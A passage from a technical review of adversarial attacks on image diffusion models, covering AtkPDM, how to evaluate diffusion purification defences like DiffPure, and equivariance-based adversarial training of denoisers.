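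In slides on the work, Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space models resist pixel-level perturbations but are susceptible to "perceptual-level" ones. Their own ablation suggests a narrower explanation, in which the loss on internal features causes most of the damage and the autoencoder keeps the perturbed picture presentable. On churches, they combined the older denoising-error loss with the autoencoder and the VGG limit. The input moved by an LPIPS of 0.13, the same as with AtkPDM+, but the edits moved by only 0.08 instead of 0.33. Plain AtkPDM, which works on pixels, disturbed the edits more than AtkPDM+ did.

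A larger perturbation budget alone does not seem to be enough either, since Xue and colleagues' direct attacks on Stable Diffusion's denoiser failed even with a limit of 256.

Images perturbed against the church model also changed the edits of a bedroom model, by an LPIPS of 0.29 compared with 0.33 on the church model. JPEG compression, cropping and light purification with Stable Diffusion did not weaken the attack. Cropping raised the LPIPS to 0.42, but some of that increase may come from the cropping itself, which moves everything in the picture. Shih and colleagues did not report testing purification with a pixel-space model, which Xue and Chen recommend as a universal way to remove such perturbations.

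Against latent models, AtkPDM did about as well as existing attacks. On church images, it changed the edits by 0.74, compared with 0.76 for Mist. Latent models already have a weak encoder, so a new way to disturb the denoiser adds little.

### Is AtkPDM a small or an unrestricted attack?

AtkPDM does not limit how much each pixel can change, and its changes probably exceed the usual limit of 8/255. If every pixel value stays within that limit, PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the mean squared pixel difference, cannot fall below 30.1 decibels. The images from AtkPDM+ averaged 28.4 to 29.4 decibels. However, the paper's PSNR figures look unreliable, because on faces they are nearly the same for AtkPDM+ as for the visibly ruined images from Diff-Protect.

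Fazlija and colleagues count attacks with a budget in a learned latent space as unrestricted, because the budget does not directly limit changes to the pixels. AtkPDM fits that part of their definition. It has not been shown to meet the part about human ratings, because Shih and colleagues judged the perturbed images by automatic measures and examples.

It is therefore best described as a perceptually limited attack, which lies between the two. VGG features set the limit, much as LPIPS does in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. The resulting LPIPS distances, 0.06 to 0.13, are smaller than those between clean images and DeepFloyd IF's edits of them in Xue and Chen's tests. Nobody has yet published an attack on a pixel-space diffusion model that makes obvious changes, such as a new colour for a car, along with a check that people still find the pictures natural.

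### When a changed output is a failure

An image editor does not output a label that can be marked wrong, so there is no clear test of whether an unrestricted attack on it has succeeded. If an attacker recolours a grey umbrella red in the input image, a good editor should return a picture with a red umbrella, so a large difference between the outputs for the original and altered images is correct. A change in the output is a failure only if it is greater than the change in the input warrants.

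How much an edit should change when its input changes depends on how much noise the editor adds. With no noise, the edit should change as much as the input, and with full noise, it should not change at all. Checking whether the edit changes more than the input is therefore not a reliable test for failure.

Even an ideal denoiser sometimes amplifies a perturbation $v$, because its prediction changes by $\mathrm{SNR}\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\,v$ to first order. For example, if a value in the clean image is equally likely to be −1 or 1 given the noisy image, its variance is 1, and at an SNR of 4 the prediction changes by four times the perturbation.

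Averaged over many images, this amplification disappears. Dividing the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives a crude estimate of the clean one, with an error covariance of $I/\mathrm{SNR}$. The ideal denoiser does at least as well in every direction, so

$$\left\|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{SNR}\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\right]v\,\right\|\le\|v\|.$$

Adding the same $v$ to many images therefore moves the average prediction by no more than the length of $v$. An attacker avoids this bound by choosing a different $v$ for each image and looking for cases where the content is ambiguous. The calculation also covers only a single denoising step, with distance measured in pixel values, rather than a whole edit judged by LPIPS.

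A more practical standard is to compare the attack with ordinary changes. Let $G(x,\omega)$ be the edit of $x$ with random draws $\omega$, and $d$ a measure of distance. Take $n$ reference images $r_i$, each made by a change of the same kind as the attack and of the same perceptual size, but without access to the denoiser. Then

$$\text{excess}=d\big(G(x',\omega),G(x,\omega)\big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(G(r_i,\omega),G(x,\omega)\big).$$

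If the excess stays clearly above zero over many images and draws, the attack has found a weakness that ordinary changes of the same size do not expose. No published attack on a diffusion model appears to use this criterion. The criterion also needs a content check, because an edited image can change by a normal amount but in the wrong way, for instance if the umbrella stays grey and the person holding it is replaced.

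### A recoloured object and a changed texture

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of change to attack classifiers, and more than 97% of their attempts on ImageNet models succeeded.

One colour attack removes the colour from a photograph and recolours it with a colourisation network. The attack adjusts the colour hints that guide this network until the classifier gives the wrong label. To keep the result believable, it preserves the true colours wherever the network is confident about them. For example, it would tend to preserve the colour of a road, which is usually grey, but could change that of an umbrella, which could be almost any colour.

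Suppose an attacker recolours an umbrella in this way and gives the picture to a diffusion editor. The reference images would show the same umbrella in other colours, equally far from the original. If the edits keep the new colour and leave the rest alone, the excess is near zero and the model has worked correctly, even if the LPIPS between the two edits is high. The model has failed if one particular shade of green causes it to badly distort the street behind the umbrella.

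A less believable colour makes it harder to judge whether a model has made a mistake. In one of Bhattad and colleagues' examples, a network painted a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the picture as a tench, a kind of fish, although a car was still plainly visible. A diffusion editor that turned this road into water would be making a mistake if the car were still recognisable in the noisy image. But if the noise were so heavy that only a blue area remained, water would be a sensible guess, because blue roads are rare.

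The texture attack adjusts a photograph until the correlations between its VGG features resemble those of another image. If that image is well chosen, the result still looks like a photograph, and most people would call it the same picture. A large change in the edit is therefore much harder to justify than in the umbrella example. Suitable reference images would have textures from randomly chosen photographs, applied at the same strength.

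AtkPDM resembles this second case because it changes deep features while the picture stays recognisable. Its church ablation comes closest to providing a reference. For the same LPIPS change in the input, the edits moved by 0.33 under AtkPDM+ and 0.08 under the older loss, so the excess would be 0.25. But the older loss tends to produce noise-like changes, which denoisers remove well. An ordinary texture change of the same size might move the edits by more than 0.08, which would make the true excess smaller.

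Whether an attack changes the edits more than the inputs also depends on the distance used. By LPIPS, AtkPDM+ changed the edits more than the inputs for every model, but by SSIM, the edits of cats and faces changed less than the inputs. AtkPDM limits the input's change in VGG features, and LPIPS also compares network features, so LPIPS may understate how much the input changed. The evidence that AtkPDM beats earlier attacks is strong, but it is less certain that the attack changes the edits more than the inputs.

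### Why perceptual training could make this attack easier

A perceptual objective could make a denoiser less sensitive to small perturbations but more sensitive to an attack like AtkPDM, because the two act at different noise levels. Shih and colleagues optimised the perturbation for one noise level at a time and found that it worked best between steps 400 and 500, although they show this only with example images. On the linear schedule, the SNR falls from about 0.24 to 0.08 over these steps, which are in the middle of the content stage. P2 weighting with $\gamma=1$ keeps 81 to 92% of the weight at these noise levels, but far less for nearly clean images.

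A denoiser that trains mostly on heavily noised images should get better at inferring content from faint evidence. This might give more influence over the result to an attacker who can add false evidence of the same kind. Graikos and colleagues found a hint of this effect, in that the model trained with REPA reacted most strongly to meaningful changes.

Feature losses have a more direct connection. Lin and Yang compute their self-perceptual loss from the middle block of a frozen denoiser, the same part of the network that AtkPDM attacks, and found that using this block alone gave the best images. Their loss rewards a denoiser for reproducing those features in its output. If a perturbation has already altered them in the input, the trained model might reproduce the alteration more faithfully. But the model learns to recover the clean image's features from a noisy one, so it might also recover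 them from an image that an attacker has perturbed.

If perceptual training made a model react more strongly to all visible changes, that alone would not be a weakness. The edits of the reference images would also move further, so the excess could stay the same. The excess would rise only if the response to adversarial changes increased more than the response to ordinary ones.

No published experiment appears to test any of this. Shih and colleagues attacked existing models and did not vary the training objective. The models that Choi and colleagues released would be a natural starting point, because AtkPDM needs only a U-Net with a middle block. One could attack a P2 model and its equally weighted counterpart, once with perturbations limited to 8/255 and once with AtkPDM, and edit a set of reference images with both models. If the argument is right, the P2 model would do better in the first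 test and show a larger excess in the second.

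## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

When an attack on a model fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak to find a perturbation that works. Evaluators of diffusion models have confused the two. In 2022, purification seemed to protect image classifiers better than adversarial training, but stronger attacks later removed about a third of purification's measured robustness. Purification is the best-studied case because a wrong label is a clear failure. The same problem affects tests of editing and generation, where failure is harder to define.

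### How an attack can fail

To attack a purifier with PGD, one needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original image. The chain rule multiplies one Jacobian for every denoising step. With $K$ steps and a purified image $\hat{x}$,

$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\;J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}\cdots J_K^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}}L.$$

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three difficulties with computing this product. The product can vanish or explode. For example, if each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, only 0.003% of it would remain. Ordinary software keeps every step in memory until it has computed the gradient, so the memory needed grows in proportion to $K$. Each purification also draws new noise, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.

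Any of these difficulties can cause gradient masking, where the attacker has no useful gradient even though perturbations that fool the model still exist. The measured accuracy is then high only because the attack failed to find them.

The memory problem led evaluators to approximate the gradient. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier but substitutes a simpler function, usually the identity, when computing the gradient. This works if the purifier changes the image very little, as JPEG compression does. Diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), so the identity is a poor substitute for them.

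Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards along the sampling path. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computed the gradient directly through those steps. This "surrogate" gradient is also approximate, but it produced much stronger attacks.

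Some failed attacks are easy to recognise. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a U-Net for its gradients left accuracy at 69% with a perturbation limit of 8/255, higher than without an attack. Other failures take expert inspection to find. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) re-examined MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. The original evaluation left them out and reported 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. With correct gradients and a limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even though the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

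### What a sound evaluation involves

Before running an attack, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure, because the same image may get different labels on different runs. Early studies purified each attacked image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) object in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, so they count a failure if any of several purifications leads to a wrong label. Under this strict rule, an image that is mislabeled after one purification in twenty has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. Kassis and colleagues therefore also report the majority label over many purifications. A fair comparison must apply the same rule to every model, on both clean and attacked images.

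The attack should use the exact gradient wherever possible, and gradient checkpointing reduces the memory this needs. The forward pass saves only the image after each denoising step. The backward pass recomputes the steps one at a time from the saved images, in reverse order. It multiplies the gradient by each step's Jacobian and discards the step's internal values before moving on. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that checkpointing doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. Without checkpointing, they ran out of memory after 150 steps of another iterative purifier.

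The gradient implementation also needs checking. Du and colleagues confirmed that their gradients differed from directly computed ones by only about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. Kassis and colleagues report errors in all earlier checkpointing code. In one case, rounding shifted the time steps slightly between the two passes, so the attack computed the denoiser's gradient at the wrong noise levels.

Next comes expectation over transformation (EOT). With $\omega$ for all the random draws in one purification and $H$ sets of draws, the averaged gradient is

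$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[L(x,\omega)\right]\approx\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_x L(x,\omega_h).$$

The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), averaging over 10 draws instead of 1 lowered a purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack from 69.04% to 55.96%. Most evaluations now use 20 draws, and Kassis and colleagues use up to 128. Papers that propose new defences have started to adopt these standards. For example, *NADD* (2026) uses a sampler with only 38 steps so that it can compute full gradients, and averages them over 20 draws.

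The attack must also run until its loss stops rising. Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps, and Du and colleagues used 100 on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim found PGD much more effective than AutoAttack. But when Du and colleagues used exact gradients, they got nearly the same result from PGD and from an AutoAttack component that adapts its step size, so adaptive steps probably don't explain why AutoAttack was weaker in Lee and Kim's tests.

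Adapting the attack to the model can mean changing its loss or the kind of perturbation it searches for, but a more elaborate loss does not necessarily make the attack stronger. DiffAttack adds a loss at intermediate steps that pushes the denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising process, which is supposed to counter vanishing gradients. When Kassis and colleagues gave both DiffAttack and a plain attack exact gradients, each reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.45%. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier, the plain attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 32.81% compared with 42.21% for DiffAttack. Computing the gradient correctly apparently mattered more than adding the extra loss.

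Finally, the evaluator should test the finished perturbations on fresh random draws. An attack that stops at its first success may have succeeded because of a lucky draw rather than a good perturbation. Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack lowered accuracy to 46.88% on CIFAR-10. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and tested each final image with 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.57%. A poor evaluation can therefore make an attack look too strong as well as too weak.

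### The corrected figures for DiffPure

Nie and colleagues tested their purification method, DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and noise added up to $t^*=0.1$. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture, without extra training data, had reached 65.24%.

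The table compares later evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All rows use a limit of 8/255 except the last, which limits the LPIPS distance to 0.05. The two rows with ten purifications use a larger classifier than Nie and colleagues used for their 70.64% result.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Purifications per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT | adjoint | 1 | 70.64% |
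| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | surrogate | 1 | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT | exact | 1 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Adaptive PGD with EOT | exact | 1 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Adaptive PGD with EOT | exact | 50, combined | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT | exact | 10, majority | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT | exact | 10, any error counts | 17.19% |
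| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack | exact | 128, majority | 2.73% |

*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for PGD with EOT and exact gradients. The later results for a single purification are therefore within about 2.4 points of one another, although different groups obtained them with different code. This is close agreement, since a test on 500 images has a standard error of about 2 points. At roughly 46%, DiffPure is almost 20 points below the adversarially trained classifier it had seemed to beat.

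The approximations also explain much of the original overestimate. In Lee and Kim's tests, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Under BPDA it was 81.45%.

On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 40.93% for a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.39% for a WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues lowered these to 22% and 34% using PGD with EOT over 20 draws, but they tested only 100 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Using AutoAttack on the WideResNet, Kassis and colleagues found 29.69% accuracy by majority vote over eight purifications of each image, and 12.11% when any error among the eight counted as a failure.

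The low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together. It passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, with separate weights for each pixel, and optimises those weights along with direct changes to the image. Kassis and colleagues argue that the purifier's noise hides such broad changes less effectively than pixel-by-pixel ones. On ImageNet, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero with all three classifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports the same result on CIFAR-10 for a newer version of DiffPure, though the defence it proposes remained much more accurate.

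These results show that robustness to small perturbations need not extend to larger, smoother ones. They do not lower the estimate for perturbations of up to 8/255, because the low-frequency attack has no such limit. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS threshold from earlier work and judged the images by examples, so the claim that people would not notice the changes is less well supported than the accuracy figures.

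### Randomness and compression

Liu and colleagues tested how much of the protection remains when the attacker knows every random number in advance. In their deterministic white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights and the exact noise the purifier will use, for instance because its random seed has leaked. They compared two samplers. DDPM, from Ho and colleagues, adds fresh noise at every denoising step. DDIM, a faster alternative, is deterministic once it has added the initial noise.

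When the attacker knew the initial noise, the DDIM purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the DDPM purifier kept a large part until the attacker also knew the noise in the denoising steps. If the initial noise alone protected the classifier, revealing it should have weakened both purifiers similarly. Liu and colleagues conclude that purification works mainly by preventing the attacker from finding the most effective direction, and only weakly by removing the perturbation. Nie and colleagues had earlier found some evidence of this, when deterministic denoising lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86% in their experiments. Liu and colleagues propose training the denoiser on adversarial perturbations.

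This result is less damaging to the original explanation than it may seem, because the theorem of Nie and colleagues, that noise makes clean and perturbed images more alike, already assumes that nobody knows the noise. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the perturbation exactly. The test therefore measures what the denoiser removes when the attacker knows the noise, which is useful to know, but most systems would not face such an attacker.

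Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test and tried to explain the robustness that remained. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a DDPM purifier had a robust accuracy of 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws. Accuracy was 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed draws. They report the corresponding figure from Liu and colleagues as 16.8%. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, fixing the draws lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. That attack used BPDA, so exact gradients might lower both numbers.

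Liu and Wei attribute the remaining robustness to compression. With fixed draws, a purifier $P_\omega$ is an ordinary function, and its compression rate for a perturbation $v$ is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|P_\omega(x+v)-P_\omega(x)\|}{\|v\|}.$$

They averaged this over random perturbations of the same scale as the attack. With noise added up to step 10, the DDPM purifier shrank differences between inputs to 0.55 of their size, and robust accuracy was 0.1%. At step 50 the figures were 0.30 and 8.6%, and at step 150 they were 0.20 and 35.3%. Results from three samplers fell on a single S-shaped curve. Robust accuracy probably rose because stronger compression makes it harder for a perturbation to move the image across the classifier's decision boundary.

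Purification can compress the differences between nearby inputs without restoring the original image. With DDPM, the attacked image was at a distance of 1.08 from the clean one before purification and 3.64 after it. The purifier moves all nearby inputs to almost the same new picture, which depends on the random draws. Changing the draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as changing the input within the attack's range. Liu and Wei also found that the purifier mainly compresses the kinds of changes that natural images lack and largely preserves the others, as an ideal denoiser would.

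Liu and Wei explain geometrically why randomness hinders an attack. For any fixed set of draws, the perturbations that fool the classifier cluster around one best direction, and an attack succeeds if its direction is close enough to that one. The best direction differs greatly between sets of draws. Perturbations optimised for two separate sets had an average correlation of 0.08, and EOT, which averages over draws, raised the correlation with the best direction for the tested draws to only 0.17. Liu and Wei regard this remaining mismatch as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove.

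Whether that name is right depends on what the attacker can know. If every pair of perturbations computed for different random draws has a correlation of 0.08, their average over infinitely many draws has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.28, with any one of them. So an attacker who cannot predict the draws could not do much better than EOT, even with perfect gradients. Part of the gap is real protection, which disappears if the attacker learns the seed and weakens if the system allows many attempts.

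Fixed draws are more informative for comparing training objectives, because the result then depends on what the denoiser does to the perturbation. Measuring the compression rate requires no gradients, so it could also serve as a low-compute first test to compare a P2 model with its equally weighted counterpart.

### Measuring changes in generated images

Whether an attack on edited or generated images appears to have worked depends on the measure. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can stay the same even if an attack replaces every image with a different, equally natural one. SSIM and LPIPS compare individual images, SSIM by brightness, contrast and local patterns at matching positions. FID is therefore suited to testing whether edits look broken, but showing that they no longer resemble the source requires SSIM or LPIPS.

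These measures can conflict within the same experiment. When Liu and Wei purified attacked images, the images became more natural as a group, as measured by FID against the clean set. But they became less faithful to their individual originals, with SSIM falling from 0.965 to 0.796. FID also had no consistent relationship with robust accuracy across samplers and noise levels.

Measuring robustness with the same perceptual features used in the training loss risks circularity. For a small change $e$ in the output, the squared distance between features is approximately $e^{\top}Me$, where $M$ depends on the network that supplies the features. Suppose $M$ gives one direction a weight of 1 and another a weight of 0.01. If an attack moves one model's output by 1 in each direction, the squared pixel distance is 2 and the squared feature distance is 1.01. A second model, trained with these features,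 might move by 0.2 and 1.4. Its squared pixel distance is also 2, but its squared feature distance is 0.06, so it appears about 17 times as robust by the measure used to train it.

That improvement is misleading to the extent that the features differ from human perception, as with the grid pattern that Lin and Yang's feature loss failed to prevent. This is an inference from how the measures work, and no published experiment appears to have tested how large the effect is. A careful evaluation would use features not used in the training or the attack, along with a pixel-based measure and human ratings. Even separate networks can fail to detect the same flaws, particularly if they were trained on the same images.

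Random draws can also produce differences that look like the effect of an attack. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 CIFAR-10 images three times. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, it ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%. If a test uses only 60 images and one purification per image, a ten-point difference between two training objectives could easily be due to chance.

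For edited images, the evaluator can first edit each clean image several times with different draws and measure how far apart the results are. In the notation used earlier for edits, the baseline is

$$b=\mathbb{E}_{\omega\neq\omega'}\left[d\big(G(x,\omega),G(x,\omega')\big)\right].$$

If the perturbation's effect, measured with the same draws for both edits, is far below $b$, the attack is detectable but changes the image less than rerunning the edit with new draws would. If the two edits use different draws, part of the difference between them comes from the draws and not the attack. FID needs a similar baseline, especially with the few hundred images that Xue and Chen used. At that sample size, shifts of up to 3 points in the pixel-space models may be only sampling noise.

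A training objective might also change the baseline. If a perceptual objective made a model's outputs vary more between draws, gradients would be noisier and an attack with the same number of draws would probably do worse, even if the denoiser removed no more of the perturbation.

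## Training the denoiser on adversarial noise

A few research groups have trained denoisers on perturbed inputs, with a loss that specifies how the prediction should change. P2 weighting and the other perceptual objectives do not directly constrain how a denoiser responds to a perturbation. The groups' results show how much robustness an objective designed for that purpose can add, and how much it reduces image quality. Any effect of a perceptual objective can be compared with these results.

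### Invariance and equivariance

A small perturbation does not change an input's label, so adversarial training of classifiers rewards invariance, meaning an output that stays the same. The obvious way to apply this to diffusion models is to penalise any change in the predicted noise.

Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) tried the invariance penalty in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* and found that it ruins the model. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the penalty had an FID of 356.9 over 50,000 generated images, compared with 7.2 for a standard model.

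If a perturbation changes the added noise from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+d$ and the predicted noise stays the same, the predicted clean image is off by $d/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$. To avoid this error, the denoiser must be equivariant, meaning that its predicted noise also shifts by exactly $d$.

When the predicted noise shifts by exactly $d$, the predicted clean image doesn't change. Equivariance in the predicted noise is therefore invariance in the predicted clean image, so the contrast with classifiers is smaller than it sounds. The failed penalty applied invariance to the predicted noise when it should have applied it to the predicted clean image.

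Briglia and colleagues also tested the invariance penalty on data simple enough to measure errors exactly. When the data were points on a plane in three-dimensional space, the sampling paths scattered and ended far from the plane. They then made artificial butterfly pictures that have 3,072 values but vary along only 25 directions. The penalty stopped the model from learning these directions properly at weights of both 0.3 and 0.03, though the smaller weight did less harm.

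### The equivariance loss

Their own loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$L = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{d},t)-[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+d]\big\|^2,$$

where $x_t^{d}=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+d)$ is the perturbed noisy image. The first term teaches the model to denoise, and the second makes its two predictions differ by exactly the perturbation. A simpler loss would ask the network to predict $\epsilon+d$ from the perturbed image. Briglia and colleagues rejected it because it never compares the two predictions with each other, so it doesn't by itself make the network's response smooth.

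For every training image, a one-step attack finds the perturbation:

1. Draw each value of $d$ at random between $-r(t)$ and $r(t)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{d},t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, which shows how to change the prediction most.
3. Move every value by $r(t)/\sqrt{3}$ in that direction, then bring any value outside the limit back to it.

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a random start. A variant that needs less compute stops after the first step and trains on random perturbations.

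The limit $r(t)$ depends on the noise level. With the default settings, a pixel value of the noisy image can move by at most

$$\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;r(t) = (1-\alpha_t) + \tfrac{8}{255}\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a random number between 0.5 and 2. With $\tau=1$, this is about 0.53 at an SNR of 1 and 0.04 at an SNR of 100. The noise itself has a standard deviation of 0.71 and 0.10 at these levels, so the limit falls faster than the noise as the image becomes cleaner. The small constant keeps the perturbation from disappearing altogether near the end. Briglia and colleagues shrink the limit because large perturbations in the content stage smooth the images too much, and they cite Choi and colleagues for that stage. An earlier version of the work, *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025), also describes the perturbation as large in the noisy phase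 and shrinking in the content phase.

The limit of 0.53 on these perturbations is more than eight times the usual 8/255, which is 0.063 on the same scale. The perturbations also apply to intermediate noisy states rather than to a finished picture that someone wants to edit.

### Where equivariance is correct

The earlier example of images that vary along some direction like a Gaussian with variance $s^2$ also shows when a denoiser should be equivariant, though none of these papers makes the calculation. If the added noise shifts by $d$ in that direction, the ideal noise prediction shifts by

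$$d\,\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t s^2+1-\alpha_t} = \frac{d}{1+\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2}.$$

Where the data do not vary, $s=0$ and the shift is exactly $d$. Equivariance is correct here because any movement in such a direction must be noise. With $s=1$ and an SNR of 1, the ideal shift is half of $d$, because the movement is equally likely to be noise or content. At an SNR of 100, it is about a hundredth of $d$, because almost any visible difference in a nearly clean image is content. With $s=1$, exact equivariance would therefore be wrong at both of these SNRs.

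The loss only encourages equivariance, and the same example gives the size of the resulting error. Let $m$ be $\lambda_t$ multiplied by the mean square of $d$ along the direction, and assume for simplicity that $d$ is random. The best linear denoiser under the full loss then keeps a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2}{1+m+\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2}$$

of any displacement in its predicted clean image. Without the penalty, $m=0$ and this is the ideal response. With the penalty, it is the response that would be ideal for data with variance $s^2/(1+m)$. The denoiser acts as if the images varied less than they do, and sampling with it produces images that really do vary less. If $m$ were 1 at every noise level, the standard deviation would fall by 29%.

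Most of the error arises at noise levels that leave the content uncertain. With $m=1$, the fraction kept falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when $\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2=1$, but only from 0.990 to 0.980 when $\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2=100$. For large-scale content with $s$ near 1, the error is therefore largest around an SNR of 1, at the boundary between the content and clean-up stages, which is a good reason to limit the perturbation there.

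The invariance penalty causes the opposite error by raising the fraction kept to $(m+\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2)/(1+m+\mathrm{SNR}\,s^2)$. Even in a direction where the data don't vary, a denoiser with $m=1$ leaves half the noise in its predicted image. This fits the noisy output that Briglia and colleagues got with the penalty.

The example may also explain why the equivariance loss does so little harm to the butterfly model. On clean butterfly data, the robust models performed about as well as the standard one. The butterfly pictures do not vary in 3,047 of their 3,072 directions, so equivariance is correct in nearly all directions. Photographs vary at least a little in most directions, and the loss does much more harm there.

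### Results on clean and contaminated data

Briglia and colleagues trained standard and robust models both on clean images and on a training set with Gaussian noise added to 90% of the images. The network received no information about which images were noisy. The heavier noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is substantial given that CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The table gives FID against clean images with 1,000 sampling steps.

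| Training data | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.2 | 28.68 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA faces, clean | 3.49 | 19.83 |
| CelebA faces, noise 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| CelebA faces, noise 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN bedrooms, clean | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| LSUN bedrooms, noise 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| LSUN bedrooms, noise 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

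The robust model is clearly worse on clean data. FID quadruples on CIFAR-10, an increase Briglia and colleagues call slight, and rises almost sixfold on bedrooms. They describe the images as smoother, with less background clutter and still recognisable objects. The penalty does not account for what people notice, so the smoothing removes useful detail along with clutter.

The order reverses when the training data is contaminated with noise. The standard model learns the added noise as part of the images and reproduces it, while the robust model mostly leaves it out. An existing method for noisy datasets requires the noise level and information about which images are affected. When Briglia and colleagues withheld or falsified the information about individual images, the method's FID on CIFAR-10 was between 94.5 and 109.7.

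On all three datasets, the robust model also scores better when trained on noisy data than on clean data. In the Gaussian example, added noise of variance $\tau_0^2$ raises the variance of the training data to $s^2+\tau_0^2$, and the penalty then lowers it to $(s^2+\tau_0^2)/(1+m)$. This may explain the better scores, since the two errors partly cancel and leave the generated images closer to the clean ones than smoothing alone would.

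Adversarial perturbations worked much better than random ones. On the contaminated CIFAR-10 sets, random perturbations gave FIDs of 79.21 and 68.04, compared with 24.70 and 24.81 for adversarial perturbations. At the lower noise level, random perturbations did worse than no robust training, although the paper describes even the random variant as far better than the baseline. In the Gaussian example, the predicted noise changes most in directions where the data do not vary. An attack that maximizes this change would tend to favor those directions, where equivariance is correct. Random perturbations spread the penalty over all directions, including those that carry content.

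The amount of smoothing depends on the overall weight of the penalty, which is 0.3 by default. With a weight of 0.1, the generated bedroom images still showed noise from the contaminated training images. Raising the weight removed more noise but also more detail, and a weight of 0.5 smoothed the images too much.

Finding the perturbation and computing the extra predictions makes training take about 2.5 times as long, but doesn't slow image generation. Fine-tuning could reduce the added training time. In a preliminary test on contaminated face images, Briglia and colleagues applied the penalty only during the last 100 epochs of training. FID was 23.3 and 25.8 at the two noise levels, which is worse than with the penalty throughout training but far better than without it.

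Robust statistics handles contaminated data differently, using losses based on divergences that limit the influence of outliers. Under squared error, an example's influence on the weights grows with its error. A loss based on the density power divergence multiplies that influence by a factor such as $\exp(-\beta e^2/2)$, where $e$ is the error in standard deviations. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is 0.78 for an error of 1 and 0.02 for an error of 4. A denoiser trained with this loss might learn less from corrupted images. But the loss does not constrain how the trained network responds to an altered input, so any benefit would be limited to robustness to contaminated training data.

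### Attacks during sampling

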